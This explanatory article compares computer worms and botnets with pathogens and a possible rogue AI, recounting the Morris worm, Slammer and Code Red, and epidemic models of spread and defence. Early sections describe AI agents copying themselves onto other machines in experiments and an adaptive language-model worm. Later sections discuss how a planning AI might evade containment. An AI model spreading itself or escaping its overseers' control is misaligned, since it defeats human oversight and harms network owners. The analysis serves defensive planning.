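# Computer worms, botnets and antivirus defense as an intermediate case between pathogens and rogue AI

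## What are worms, botnets and rogue AI, and why compare them with pathogens?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, usually without any action by the user. A computer virus inserts copies of its code into other programs or files, and it spreads only when somebody runs or opens them. Both are types of malware, or malicious software. People have described such programs in the language of disease for more than forty years, and defenders still speak of infections, outbreaks and quarantine.

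The comparison between worms and pathogens has recently gained a second use, in considering how to defend against an AI system that spreads itself outside experiments. In experiments, AI systems have broken into computers and set up working copies of themselves there. People have long experience fighting germs and worms, which also copy themselves, and worms are the closer match to such an AI system. But an AI system could reason about each computer it reached, whereas germs change by blind mutation and a worm's code does only what its author wrote.

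### One infection, from first contact to first order

Suppose a dentist's office keeps its records on a computer that shares files over the network. One night the computer receives a message from an infected machine in another country, which has been sending the same message to random addresses, including the office's.

The file-sharing program on the office computer has a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. The program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for each incoming message but never checks the message's length. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that flaws of this kind made up roughly half of the major security flaws of the preceding twenty years. The program's maker learned of the flaw a month ago and released a patch, an update that removes it, but the office has not installed it. Large institutions are often slow to install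 patches too, because they test them first.

The message is an exploit, code that takes advantage of the vulnerability. It is too long for the memory set aside for it, and the excess spills into memory from which the computer reads its next instructions. The computer runs the instructions in the excess, which fetch the rest of the worm from the sending machine and start it. Soon the office computer is sending the same message to other computers.

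So far the code has only spread. The payload is whatever else it does, such as encrypting or erasing files. Weaver and colleagues found that worms most commonly had no payload, or one that did not work. Here the payload connects to an internet address the author wrote into it, reports the newly infected machine, and waits.

The operator, the person or group who wrote, updates or commands the malicious code, is at the other end. The connection is the command and control channel, through which infected machines receive orders and updates. The office computer now belongs to a botnet, a set of infected computers that take orders from a common operator. With enough machines, an operator can flood websites until they fail, or steal and corrupt information on a large scale, as Staniford, Paxson and Weaver warned in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002). The first order arrives at nine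 in the evening. Until then, no person had made any decision about this particular computer. The order is to send as many requests as possible to an online shop, which the operator chose that afternoon after its owner refused to pay for protection.

Some worms don't build a botnet, and others need the victim's help. Many early worms travelled by email and ran only when somebody opened the attachment. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) still counts these as worms.

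### Where the biological words came from

The word "worm" comes from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which a program called a tapeworm spreads through a computer network and nobody can stop it. John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center borrowed the name for programs that did useful work at night on the center's hundred or so idle computers, as they recount in *The "Worm" Programs* (1982). One morning they found dozens of machines crashed. Copies were still running somewhere in the building, and some of the machines that might hold them were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp sent a special message they had built in as an emergency stop. It halted every copy, leaving 100 machines down.

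"Virus" in its technical sense dates from November 1983, when Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, thought of a program that would plant copies of itself in other programs. His teacher Len Adleman supplied the name, though the novelist David Gerrold had used the word for unwanted code in the early 1970s, according to *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994). *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes five trials on a shared university machine, in each of which the virus gained every access right on the system within an hour. While extending the analogy to cures, Cohen proved that no program can recognize every virus without error. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) treats the infection of other programs as the essential property of a virus, so his definition excludes worms.

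### Rogue AI and open-weight models

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and of any authorized user. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts a narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers systems that operate outside *anyone's* control. A stolen model working for the thief would be rogue under the first definition but not the second. Journalists use the word more freely. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* applied it to AI agents that took unauthorized actions online in a British safety evaluation.

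Policy planners tend to imagine something larger. The research organization RAND ran an exercise, described in *Infinite Potential*, in which players advised the US president on a global cyberattack. After a week of game time, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, and that their motives were unknown.

These AI systems run on language models, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are fixed during training. An open-weight model is one that anyone with the hardware can download and run. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse service to a customer who misuses the model, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive worm, one that uses a language model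 to work out a different attack for each target. The worm ran inside an isolated test network on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor, so no vendor could cut it off.

### Pathogen, worm and rogue AI compared

| | Pathogen | Worm | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed of copying** | Limited by contact between hosts | Seconds to minutes per machine | Slower than a worm, because the model is a large file |
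| **Source of variation** | Random mutation, then natural selection | Programmers | Its own reasoning, as well as any programmers |
| **Fidelity of copies** | Imperfect | Normally exact | Weights normally exact; stored notes and instructions may differ |
| **What a host must supply** | Living cells of a suitable kind | Software with the right flaw | A way in, plus hardware that can run the model or a link to such hardware |
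| **Dependence on an operator** | None | None for spreading; needed for new orders and new methods | None |
| **Ability to plan** | None | None in the code; the operator plans | Present wherever the model runs or can be reached |

The last column is the least certain. It rests on experiments under favorable conditions and on general knowledge of how the software works.

Computer worms and rogue AI both travel at network speed, but AI takes longer to copy because its files are much larger. Spafford put a typical virus at 200 to 4,000 bytes. In a self-replication test covered in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the AI agent had to copy a weight file of about 119 gigabytes, which takes a quarter of an hour even on a one-gigabit line with no other traffic. The Code Red worm of 2001 took about 12 hours to reach some 360,000 machines, nearly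 all those vulnerable to it. Guan and colleagues' worm averaged 5.1 generations of copies in seven days.

Germs gain new traits through random mutation. Computer viruses, as Spafford observed, change only through the work of programmers. Some viruses scramble their own appearance each time they copy themselves, but their behavior stays the same, and a person designed the scrambling. If one method of attack failed, an AI system could devise a new one itself.

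*Fidelity.* Errors in copying a pathogen's genome produce the variation that natural selection acts on. A damaged program is far more likely to crash than to improve, and Shoch and Hupp suspected that a corrupted copy of their worm had crashed 100 machines. An AI's weights can be copied as exactly as any other file, though two copies may come to hold different information about their surroundings.

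A worm benefits from monoculture, a population of host machines that run the same software and so share the same flaws. An AI also needs computing power. In 1994 Spafford accepted that somebody might write a virus able to evolve, but he expected it to be larger than its hosts' operating systems and doubted that enough machines could run it. He was discussing evolution rather than reasoning, but he was right about the size. There is now less reason for his doubt about the number of hosts, because in the experiment by Guan and colleagues, small devices that could not run the model sent their queries to infected machines that could.

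A worm or virus can keep spreading after its author loses interest in it. Spafford expected several hundred established viruses to go on circulating for years even if nobody wrote another. But without an operator, such code doesn't gain new methods. Some early worms therefore fetched updates. One of them, Hybris, looked for new modules on public discussion boards and verified each cryptographically before running it.

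The analogy between a rogue AI and a germ or worm is weakest on planning, because a rogue AI could plan ahead and neither a germ nor a worm can.

### The inference, and the premise that needs checking

One could argue from this comparison that defenders could contain a rogue AI because they contain pathogens and worms. Worms spread faster than pathogens, and a rogue AI would also copy itself from host to host, as both do.

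A rogue AI would face some of the same constraints as a worm. It would need computers to run on and would have to get into them, often through vulnerabilities that patches close. Its copies would have to cross networks that defenders can block. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, told Live Science that one self-copying agent was "more a worm with a planner attached".

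But the argument also assumes that the advantages that made containment possible carry over to rogue AI. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives reason to doubt this. It describes measures such as firewalls and malware detection as essential but possibly insufficient, and says containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anybody detects the danger. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, and the doubt probably applies to some advantages and not others. Unplugging the network cable works however clever the code is. A patch stops a worm because every copy uses the same exploit, but it may not stop a system that can look for another way in.

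Worms had a reasoning adversary too. They "are ultimately written by humans", as Weaver and colleagues put it, and humans can study a defense and release a new version. Unlike with rogue AI, the reasoning stayed with the operator and did not travel with the code.

The practice next door to the dentist's did install the patch. When the infected machine sends its message there, nothing happens, and the code goes on to the next address. It cannot diagnose the failure, and it can try a weak password instead only if its author programmed that in beforehand. Days later the operator may notice that few new machines are connecting, work out why, write another exploit and send it through the command and control channel, but defenders have had time to patch in the meantime. An operator with thousands of machines to manage also cannot study each target, and defenders may be able to cut the channel that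 carries the new exploit. Defenders have these openings against worms that "cannot agentically change their code after release", the kind on which Halstead and Righetti focus their risk estimates.

Each copy of an adaptive worm either carries the ability to reason or gets it from a directly connected infected machine. Earlier worms lacked this ability, and a person had to do any reasoning remotely. The record of past worms therefore has to be examined for which defensive successes depended on that limitation.

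"Contain" is also a loose word that can mean three different things. In the strict sense, containment means stopping the spread of malicious code or cutting off the operator's control over it. Disinfection means cleaning an infected machine, and eradication means removing the last copy. If a network provider blocks the address from which the dentist's computer receives commands, it has contained the botnet there, but the computer is still infected. A technician who wipes the machine and installs the patch has disinfected it, but other machines still carry the worm. Eradicating the worm would require cleaning all of them, as well as the forgotten backup disk from which an assistant restores a file next year. Gruetzemacher's framework for AI incidents includes a related distinction between containment and "threat neutralization".

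Containment is often enough against a worm, because the surviving copies keep behaving the same way and the same barrier keeps working. Pathogens sometimes get past a barrier through undirected mutation. A surviving copy of a system that can plan might look for a way around the barrier. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines options for countering a rogue AI that has already spread across the globe, including measures as extreme as a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and a shutdown of the entire internet.

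## How did the Morris worm spread, and how was it stopped?

On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers used mostly for research. By the next morning many of those machines had slowed almost to a halt. The worm had no payload. On each infected machine it hid, guessed passwords and looked for other machines to attack. Morris had not built a command and control channel for changing its behavior after release.

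The outbreak is well documented because the people who fought it analyzed the worm and published their findings. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Program* (1988) describes the code routine by routine, and his *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) gives a chronology. Eichin and Rochlis's *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989) recounts the outbreak from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where they helped analyze the worm. Investigators disagreed about where it started. Cornell's mail logs show tests from October 19 and a launch at 5:01 p.m. on November 2, but some thought Morris had started it on an MIT machine that he reached from Cornell.

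### Four ways into a machine

The finger service provided information about a computer's users, such as whether somebody was logged in. It had the same kind of memory flaw as the file-sharing program at the dentist's office, so the worm could get in by sending an overlong request.

Sendmail, the program that handled mail on most machines running the Unix operating system, had a debugging feature that let a tester address a message to a program instead of a person. The machine would then run the message as commands. Many vendors shipped sendmail with this feature switched on. According to Eichin and Rochlis, several people had reported the problem to the developers at Berkeley, but the next release still had it.

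The worm also exploited trust between machines. People with accounts on several computers could list the ones they could log in from without a password, and the worm read these lists to find machines that would let it in. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) points out that individual users had made many of these links between organizations, and administrators did not control them.

When the worm needed a password, it tried to guess it. Unix kept encrypted passwords in a file that every user could read, so the worm could encrypt its guesses and compare the results without leaving a trace in the security logs. It tried the user's name forwards and backwards, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's own spelling dictionary. Some sites told Spafford that this method quickly found more than half of their passwords. A guessed password often worked on the same person's accounts on other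 machines.

By all four routes, the worm first sent a 99-line program that the target machine had to compile, that is, translate into instructions it could run. This program then fetched the main part of the worm in two already compiled versions, one for Sun 3 workstations and one for VAX computers, both running Berkeley's variety of Unix. Neither version worked on any other machine. Morris had written the finger attack only for the VAX, and on a Sun it just crashed the finger program. Spafford notes that a programmer could have written a Sun version in a few hours, but the worm had no way to produce one, so it kept sending Suns an attack that could never succeed. At the University of Pennsylvania, where no machine was susceptible, logs recorded 210 attempts in 12 hours.

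Most computers on the network were therefore never in danger. Eichin and Rochlis took this as an argument for variety in software, which they compared to genetic diversity.

### One copy in seven

Morris seems to have meant the worm to go unnoticed. It ran under the name of a common Unix program, deleted its files from disk, and replaced itself with a fresh process every few minutes so that none ran suspiciously long. To keep copies from piling up, a new copy looked for another on the same machine. If it found one, the two randomly selected which of them was supposed to quit.

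But one copy in seven skipped this check and stayed for good. Spafford thought the worm's author probably feared that defenders would run a fake worm that answered the check and made real copies quit. The exception defeated the safeguard. If neighboring machines infected a computer 70 times in one night, about ten permanent copies would remain even if the check worked perfectly in all other cases, and each would keep attacking other machines, including infected ones.

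The check often failed. A copy selected to quit still did much of its password guessing first. Copies that arrived within a few seconds of one another could fail to detect each other. On a busy machine, the exchange between two copies took too long and both kept running, so the check worked worst on machines that already had the most copies. After 12 hours, a copy erased its record of which machines it had infected and could try to infect them again.

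Administrators measured the result as load, the number of processes waiting for the processor. A machine that linked one network to another normally had a load below 10 at night. At the University of Utah, the load rose to 100 within about an hour of infection, and Princeton's main computer crashed at 68. Spafford considered the one-in-seven rule the likely main cause of the overload, while Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the timing errors. The code contained both faults, but the sources don't establish exactly how much each contributed.

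The overload is also why people noticed the worm so soon. At Berkeley, Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley spotted an unusual load shortly after the first infection there, at 10:04 p.m. With a working check, the worm might have spread unnoticed for much longer. Early detection in 1988 was thus mostly the result of Morris's mistake, and it is weak evidence of how well defenders could have found a more careful worm. Morris could not correct the mistake because the worm could not report its progress or receive instructions, and it lacked the emergency stop that Shoch and Hupp had built into theirs.

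### How many machines did it infect?

The usual figure is that the Morris worm infected 6,000 of 60,000 computers. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a study by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, says the worm "reportedly" infected up to 6,000.

The estimate of 6,000 infected machines goes back to a television interview at MIT on Thursday night. Two MIT officials told the crew that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 percent of MIT's own 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis admit that the 10 percent was "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole Internet, and some wrote that *at least* 6,000 machines had been infected.

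Infection rates varied widely between sites. Pennsylvania had no infections, while one center of the research institute SRI shut down more than 120 machines and found that between a third and a half were infected. Orman writes that at least one computer in 20 was infected, which would make at least 3,000. She also points out that nobody mapped the worm's progress, because sites closed their security holes and moved on, so it is not known which route spread it most. The evidence supports no estimate much more precise than "thousands", and without counts over time nobody can fit a growth equation to the outbreak.

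### From the first alarm to a readable copy

The times that follow are Eastern and come mostly from Spafford, who warns that the clocks on some machines were off.

By 11:40 p.m. on Wednesday the Berkeley group had worked out that the worm was using sendmail and the trust between machines, and had begun shutting down other network services as a precaution. At 2:38 a.m. Peter Yee of Berkeley posted "We are under attack" to a widely read mailing list. By early morning people at Berkeley and MIT had captured copies of the worm.

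Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent the first remedy at 5:54 a.m., about thirteen hours after the launch. It included a patch for sendmail and a suggestion to rename the compiler, the linker (the program that joins compiled pieces together), or both. Renaming was the better idea because every route ended with the target machine compiling the worm's first program, so it also blocked routes that nobody had yet discovered. A human intruder would have looked for the renamed compiler, but the worm had no instructions for doing so.

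At Purdue, the worm had so overloaded the machines that Spafford could not read his mail, including Bostic's message. He blamed a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. He read the message at 8:18 and forwarded it to more than 30 administrators, most of whom had not yet heard of the worm.

The sendmail patch gave some sites false confidence. On Thursday afternoon, Purdue staff found the worm back on machines that already had the patch. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the patch was not enough on its own, but they had not publicized this. The worm was also getting in through a still-unidentified flaw in the finger service. Around 6 p.m., Ron Hoffmann of MIT saw an attack coming from a supposedly safe machine, under a user name that only the finger service used there. Bill Sommerfeld then confirmed the flaw by writing a harmless program that got in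 the same way and sent back the word "Bozo!"

Purdue found the simplest defense that evening. The worm built itself under the file name "sh" in the same place on the disk, so administrators could block it by creating a folder with that name there. Morris had written the code to choose a different name if an old file called "sh" was in the way and the worm could not delete it. But the code checked only for files, so it did not detect the folder.

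Meanwhile, several groups were decompiling the worm, turning its machine instructions back into readable code. The worm's author had disguised the text inside the code with a simple cipher, which students at MIT had undone by 9 p.m. on Thursday. The Berkeley group started decompiling at about 9:30, and the MIT group divided up the routines after midnight. MIT also set up two workstations behind a barrier to watch the worm run. The team couldn't infect the target machine until 3:40 a.m., when it had read enough of the code to know how to start the worm.

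MIT finished decompiling the worm at 5:00 a.m. on Friday, 36 hours after the launch, and Berkeley finished four hours later. Bostic posted the final patches that afternoon. According to GAO, most sites had removed the worm after two days.

### What disconnecting cost

Many sites responded by disconnecting from the network. MIT's Media Lab did so late on Wednesday because the worm was using computing power that people needed, and they could manage without the network. The lab told users it would stay disconnected until somebody found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email". The Defense Communications Agency closed the links between the military network and the main research network for almost 24 hours.

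Eichin and Rochlis rated full isolation from the network very effective against the worm and easy to carry out, though often inconvenient. Shutting down only the mail service was a mistake, because the worm had other ways in and the site could no longer receive the fix. It also kept warnings from reaching other sites, since some of the machines that went down relayed mail to them.

| Message | Sent | What happened to it |
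|---|---|---|
| Anonymous warning with instructions | Thursday, 3:34 a.m. | Reached an MIT mail server on Saturday at 5:59 a.m. |
| Berkeley's first explanation of the finger attack | Thursday, 8:07 a.m. | Colleagues did not read it for more than 12 hours |
| Spafford's forwarded warning | Thursday, 8:18 a.m. | Reached the University of Maryland at 9:00 p.m. |
| Purdue's explanation of the finger attack | Thursday, about 6 p.m. | Never left Purdue, because of a mail error |
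| New patches for sendmail and finger | Thursday, 7:19 p.m. | Arrived damaged, and at many sites only on Friday |

The anonymous warning came from Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned. It listed three steps: turn off or repair the finger service, remove sendmail's debugging feature, and turn off the service that ran commands for remote users. Sudduth named the finger flaw more than four hours before anybody at Berkeley worked it out, and 16 hours before an explanation reached the defenders' mailing list. One relay held his message for most of the delay, probably because it was offline. Eichin and Rochlis say the message waited there for 20 hours, but the time stamps they reprint give about 47.

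Even if the message had arrived promptly, it might not have helped. It came from a made-up address and ended with the hope that it was all a hoax, so an administrator reading it at four in the morning would have had little reason to trust it. Even Bostic's patches had this problem, since few recipients could check that he had sent them.

Eichin and Rochlis concluded that sites that disconnected at the first sign of trouble hurt themselves and the community. Their own university stayed online throughout and had the experts and Unix source code to make use of the connection. A small site where nobody could install a patch lost less by disconnecting. But it still needed the fix before it could safely reconnect, and machines on a disconnected local network could keep reinfecting one another. At the MIT Statistics Center, machines kept reinfecting one another as staff tried to clean them.

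### The founding of CERT and the reading of the code

During the crisis, people mostly telephoned people they already knew, and nobody had a reliable list of whom to call at other universities at night. On November 8 the National Computer Security Center, a US government body whose chief scientist was Morris's father, held a review in Baltimore. Its papers, *Post Mortem of 3 November Attack*, include a recommendation that a "quick response team" have a common set of analysis tools. Eichin and Rochlis thought tools had mattered less than people expected, since they and their colleagues had done most of the work by hand.

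The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency soon paid for the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), later known as the CERT Coordination Center. Kelty writes in *The Morris Worm* that CERT was based at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and treats it as one of two lasting responses to the worm. The other was the prosecution of Morris, who received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. CERT collected reports of vulnerabilities and passed on fixes, but it had no power over how companies wrote software. Fifteen years later, Orman counted at least 200 reports in its database of the kind of memory flaw the worm had exploited in finger.

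CERT addressed the problem of getting knowledge to the people who needed it. Analysts had learned about the worm from captured copies. The first remedies required only simple observation and went out a full day before anyone had read the whole program. Administrators had feared that the worm was secretly altering files or had left something behind to go off later, but a complete reading of the code showed that it did neither. Analysts also published a tool that repeated the password attack using the worm's own word list, so that administrators could find the weak passwords first.

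What researchers learned from one copy of the worm in a laboratory applied to thousands of others only because the copies were all the same and did not change. Spafford pointed out that an attacker could have released one version to the public and a few special versions against chosen targets, and that nobody had systematically compared copies from different sites. He thought this was very unlikely in the case of the Morris worm.

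When the defenders worried about new behavior, they worried mainly that other people would modify the worm. The MIT team decided not to publish its readable version because it feared that somebody would add a destructive line or two and release "a damaging mutated strain". Spafford doubted that secrecy would do more than buy time, and by December 8 he knew of at least eleven decompiled versions. The copies already running would have kept using the same four ways in, whatever anybody built from those versions.

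## How fast can a worm spread, and how fast must defenders react?

By 2001 several sites were logging worm attacks around the clock, so researchers could fit a growth equation to an outbreak, which nobody could do for the Morris worm. They could then calculate how soon a worm would reach most of its targets, and so how long defenders would have to stop it.

### The growth equation

Suppose that N machines on the Internet have the flaw that a worm exploits, and that I of them already carry the worm. Each infected machine attacks addresses at random. At first nearly every vulnerable machine it finds is still healthy, and it infects K of them per unit of time. Later, a share I/N of the vulnerable machines it finds already have the worm, and its rate of new infections drops to K(1 − I/N). Multiplying this rate by the number of infected machines gives the growth of the whole outbreak:

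dI/dt = K I (1 − I/N)

The left side, dI/dt, is the number of new infections per unit of time. While I is small, the bracket is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially, doubling every 0.69/K (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). As I approaches N, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops because hardly anything is left to infect. Growth is fastest when I reaches N/2, where it equals KN/4.

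If T is the moment at which half the machines carry the worm, the solution is

I/N = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

For a worm that starts on one machine, T comes about ln(N)/K after the start.

K depends on how fast the worm scans and how common its targets are. The Internet then had 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses, so a machine that sends r probes per second to random addresses finds K = rN/2³² vulnerable machines per second.

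Epidemiologists had long used this equation for diseases in which each person is equally likely to infect anyone else. Staniford and colleagues applied it to the Code Red worm of 2001. They assumed that N stays constant during the outbreak, K is the same for every machine, and infected machines stay infected. The equation fits random scanning better than it fits most human diseases, because people mostly infect those around them.

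### Slammer, worked through

The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003. It exploited a memory flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had released a patch the year before. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines and that the number infected doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) in the first minute.

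A doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that K = 0.693/8.5, or about 0.0815 per second. At first, then, each infected machine infected another about every 12 seconds. Dividing the natural logarithm of 75,000 (11.23) by K gives 138 seconds. By this calculation, half the vulnerable machines had the worm less than two and a half minutes after the first one did, and 90 percent had it 27 seconds later.

The measurements agree with the early part of this curve. Moore and colleagues could not count infected machines in the first minutes, partly because errors in the worm's random number generator kept some copies from probing the addresses the researchers were monitoring, so they inferred the worm's progress from the number of probes. In one set of data, the equation fitted extremely well until the probe count suddenly leveled off. The worm reached its peak of 55 million probes per second after about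 three minutes and had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

The count leveled off because the worm ran out of bandwidth. Slammer was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. Early on, that was about 4,000 per second on average. At that rate 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million probes per second, more than five times the actual peak of 55 million. But the copies shared the same links, and some networks failed under the load, so K fell as the worm spread, which the equation does not allow for. The slowdown protected few machines, because even at the peak rate each Internet address would be probed about every 78 seconds on average.

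The published figures are not quite consistent. Moore and colleagues also put the initial rate at 7 new victims per minute for each infected machine, and call this equivalent to doubling every 8.5 seconds. In the equation, 7 per minute means doubling every 5.9 seconds. Dividing 60 by 7 gives 8.6, so they may have left out the attacks that new victims make in the meantime. At the faster rate, half the machines would have had the worm after 96 seconds instead of 138, but both times are too short for an administrator to respond, especially on a Saturday morning.

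Within an hour, many sites were blocking the port, or numbered channel, that Slammer used. Conditions for filtering were close to ideal, because the worm was easy to recognize and hardly any important traffic used the port. The filters relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine was already infected. Removing the worm was easy. IT World Canada quoted advice to reboot the server, then patch it or close the port. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later article by the same researchers, points out that if the worm had stopped scanning after ten minutes, many of the infected machines might never have been identified.

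### Code Red and Witty

Code Red attacked Microsoft web servers. The first version, seen on July 13, 2001, spread slowly because its random number generator always started from the same value, so every copy attacked the same addresses in the same order. A second version corrected this and infected almost 360,000 machines in about fourteen hours on July 19. Each copy attacked through 99 parallel processes, and each process had to wait for a reply before continuing, so network delays limited Code Red long before bandwidth did.

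Staniford and colleagues fitted a K of 1.8 per hour to the outbreak, which gives a doubling time of 23 minutes. Moore and colleagues report 37 minutes. Setting the highest measured rate, 2,000 new infections per minute, equal to KN/4 gives 31 minutes. The equation therefore describes the outbreak only roughly, but by any of these figures Slammer doubled more than 150 times as fast.

Code Red contained an instruction to stop spreading at midnight UTC and resume on August 1, though some machines with wrong clocks kept spreading it in the meantime. When it resumed, K was only 0.7. The code had not changed, and K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had fixed more than half of them during the eleven-day pause. The worm had no way to detect that it was losing targets and resume early.

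Witty, released in March 2004, also fit into one packet. It attacked firewall products with only about 12,000 vulnerable installations, yet reached most of them in about 45 minutes. Before Slammer, attackers saw little point in aiming a scanning worm at fewer than 20,000 machines, because a random probe would rarely find one. Moore and colleagues had warned that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour.

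### When does cleaning stop an outbreak?

Nobody removes the worm from a machine in the growth equation. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM had already studied the case in which people do, in *Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses* (1991). Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij (2009), in *Virus Spread in Networks*, restate their model. With δ for the cure rate, the share of infected machines that people clean per unit of time, it becomes

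dI/dt = K I (1 − I/N) − δ I

When few machines are infected, the right side is close to (K − δ) I, so the infection grows if K is larger than δ and dies out if K is smaller. The ratio K/δ is the number of machines that one infected machine infects, early in an outbreak, before somebody cleans it. The infection grows only if this ratio exceeds 1, which is called the epidemic threshold.

Above the threshold the infection neither dies out nor reaches every machine. It settles at the level where new infections balance cures. Setting dI/dt to zero gives

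I/N = 1 − δ/K

If a virus on floppy disks spreads from each infected machine to a new one every 20 days, and people take 30 days to find and remove it, then δ/K is 20/30 and a third of the machines will have the virus at any time. If people removed it in 19 days instead, the virus would disappear, even though no removal was perfect and nobody had protected a machine in advance.

Van Mieghem and colleagues calculate that in a large, densely connected network, a virus above the threshold takes so long to die out that in practice it never does. In theory it eventually would, because at some point people would happen to have cleaned every machine at the same time.

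The threshold helps explain why most early viruses never became common. In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), Kephart and White examined virus incidents in a large population of office PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had turned up, partly because many were below the threshold. Infections by those that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially, which is consistent with people swapping disks mostly with the same few colleagues.

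People cannot clean machines quickly enough to keep a fast worm below the threshold. For Slammer, they would have had to clean each machine within 12 seconds of its infection. For Code Red they would have had about 33 minutes, but it took sixteen days for most owners to remove the flaw. The viruses of 1991 spread slowly enough that a technician with a disk could help contain them.

The model also assumes that a cleaned machine can catch the same infection again, as happens when someone removes a worm without installing a patch. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié analyze the other case, in which a patched machine cannot be infected again. In *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010), Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues showed that one threshold rule covers both cases and any pattern of connections between machines. The rule depends on the pattern only through the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records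 which machines connect to which.

### Networks with a few very connected machines

A virus that mails itself to everyone in an address book can travel only along existing links, and some people have far more links than others. Physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani argued in 2001 that this unevenness can remove the epidemic threshold, a natural limit on spread. Physics World's *Internet aids the spread of computer viruses* reported their finding that the Internet has no such limit.

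A machine with very many links, called a hub, is likely to catch an infection and passes it to many others. If somebody cleans the hub, a neighbor soon reinfects it. In this kind of calculation, an infection persists if the infection rate per link, divided by the cure rate, exceeds ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, where k is the number of links a machine has and the angle brackets stand for averages over all machines.

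In a large network where every machine has 4 links, the threshold is the average number of links divided by the average of their squares, 4/16, or 0.25. If one machine in every thousand has 1,000 links instead, the average number of links rises only to about 5, but the average of the squares rises from 16 to about 1,016, and the threshold falls to 0.005. An infection can then persist even if it is about fifty times less contagious. Among the networks that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied, larger ones have larger hubs, so the threshold approaches zero as the network grows.

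There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. A real network is finite, so its threshold is low but never zero. Van Mieghem and colleagues add that networks without hubs can also have a vanishing threshold, because the threshold falls in any network whose average number of links per machine keeps rising as the network grows. Alun Lloyd, who studies the mathematics of epidemics, objected in eWeek's *Under the Microscope* that the model lets a machine catch the same virus repeatedly, and that the best-connected machines usually belong to the people who are best at dealing with viruses.

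Defenders can also use a network's hubs to limit outbreaks. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, mapped a network of 16,881 nodes from the address books at a large computer installation. Removing up to a tenth of the nodes, starting with those that had the most outgoing links, considerably reduced the possible size of outbreaks. This would not have helped against Slammer or Code Red, because they spread by trying random IP addresses rather than by using address books.

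### How quickly must a defense react?

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), simulated how quickly an automatic defense would have to act. They placed 360,000 vulnerable machines among the 4.3 billion internet addresses and had each infected machine send 10 probes per second, roughly as Code Red did. Because a worm that happens to find a few vulnerable machines early spreads much faster than average, they ran each setting at least 100 times and judged defenses by the 95th percentile of infections. With no defense, the worm had infected 55 percent of the vulnerable machines after four hours in the average run, and 80 percent at the 95th percentile. A defense counted as completely effective if no more than 1 percent of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

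The simulation compared two defenses. In one, healthy machines refuse all traffic from addresses known to be infected. In the other, they refuse any message that contains a signature, a pattern of bytes that identifies the worm. The reaction time is the delay between an infection and the moment when every healthy machine can act on it, including the time it takes to detect the infection.

Blocking addresses worked if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. With these settings, K in the equation is about 0.00084 per second, so an infected machine takes 20 minutes on average to find its next victim. Blocking a machine has the same effect on the outbreak as cleaning it, so the 20-minute limit is the epidemic threshold. If defenders are slower, each machine infects more than one other on average before it is blocked, and the worm keeps spreading.

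Content filtering worked if defenders reacted within two hours. One captured copy of the worm was enough, because the filter then stopped attacks from every infected machine, including those nobody had found yet.

| Probes per second | Average time to find the next victim | Reaction time needed to block addresses | Reaction time needed to filter content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
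| 100 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 12 seconds | not stated | 2 minutes |

The second column is calculated from the formula for K, and the other columns come from the simulations. The first row is for holding the worm to 1 percent of vulnerable machines. The other rows are for holding it to about 10 percent, although *Internet Quarantine* in one place links the 18-minute figure to the 1 percent limit.

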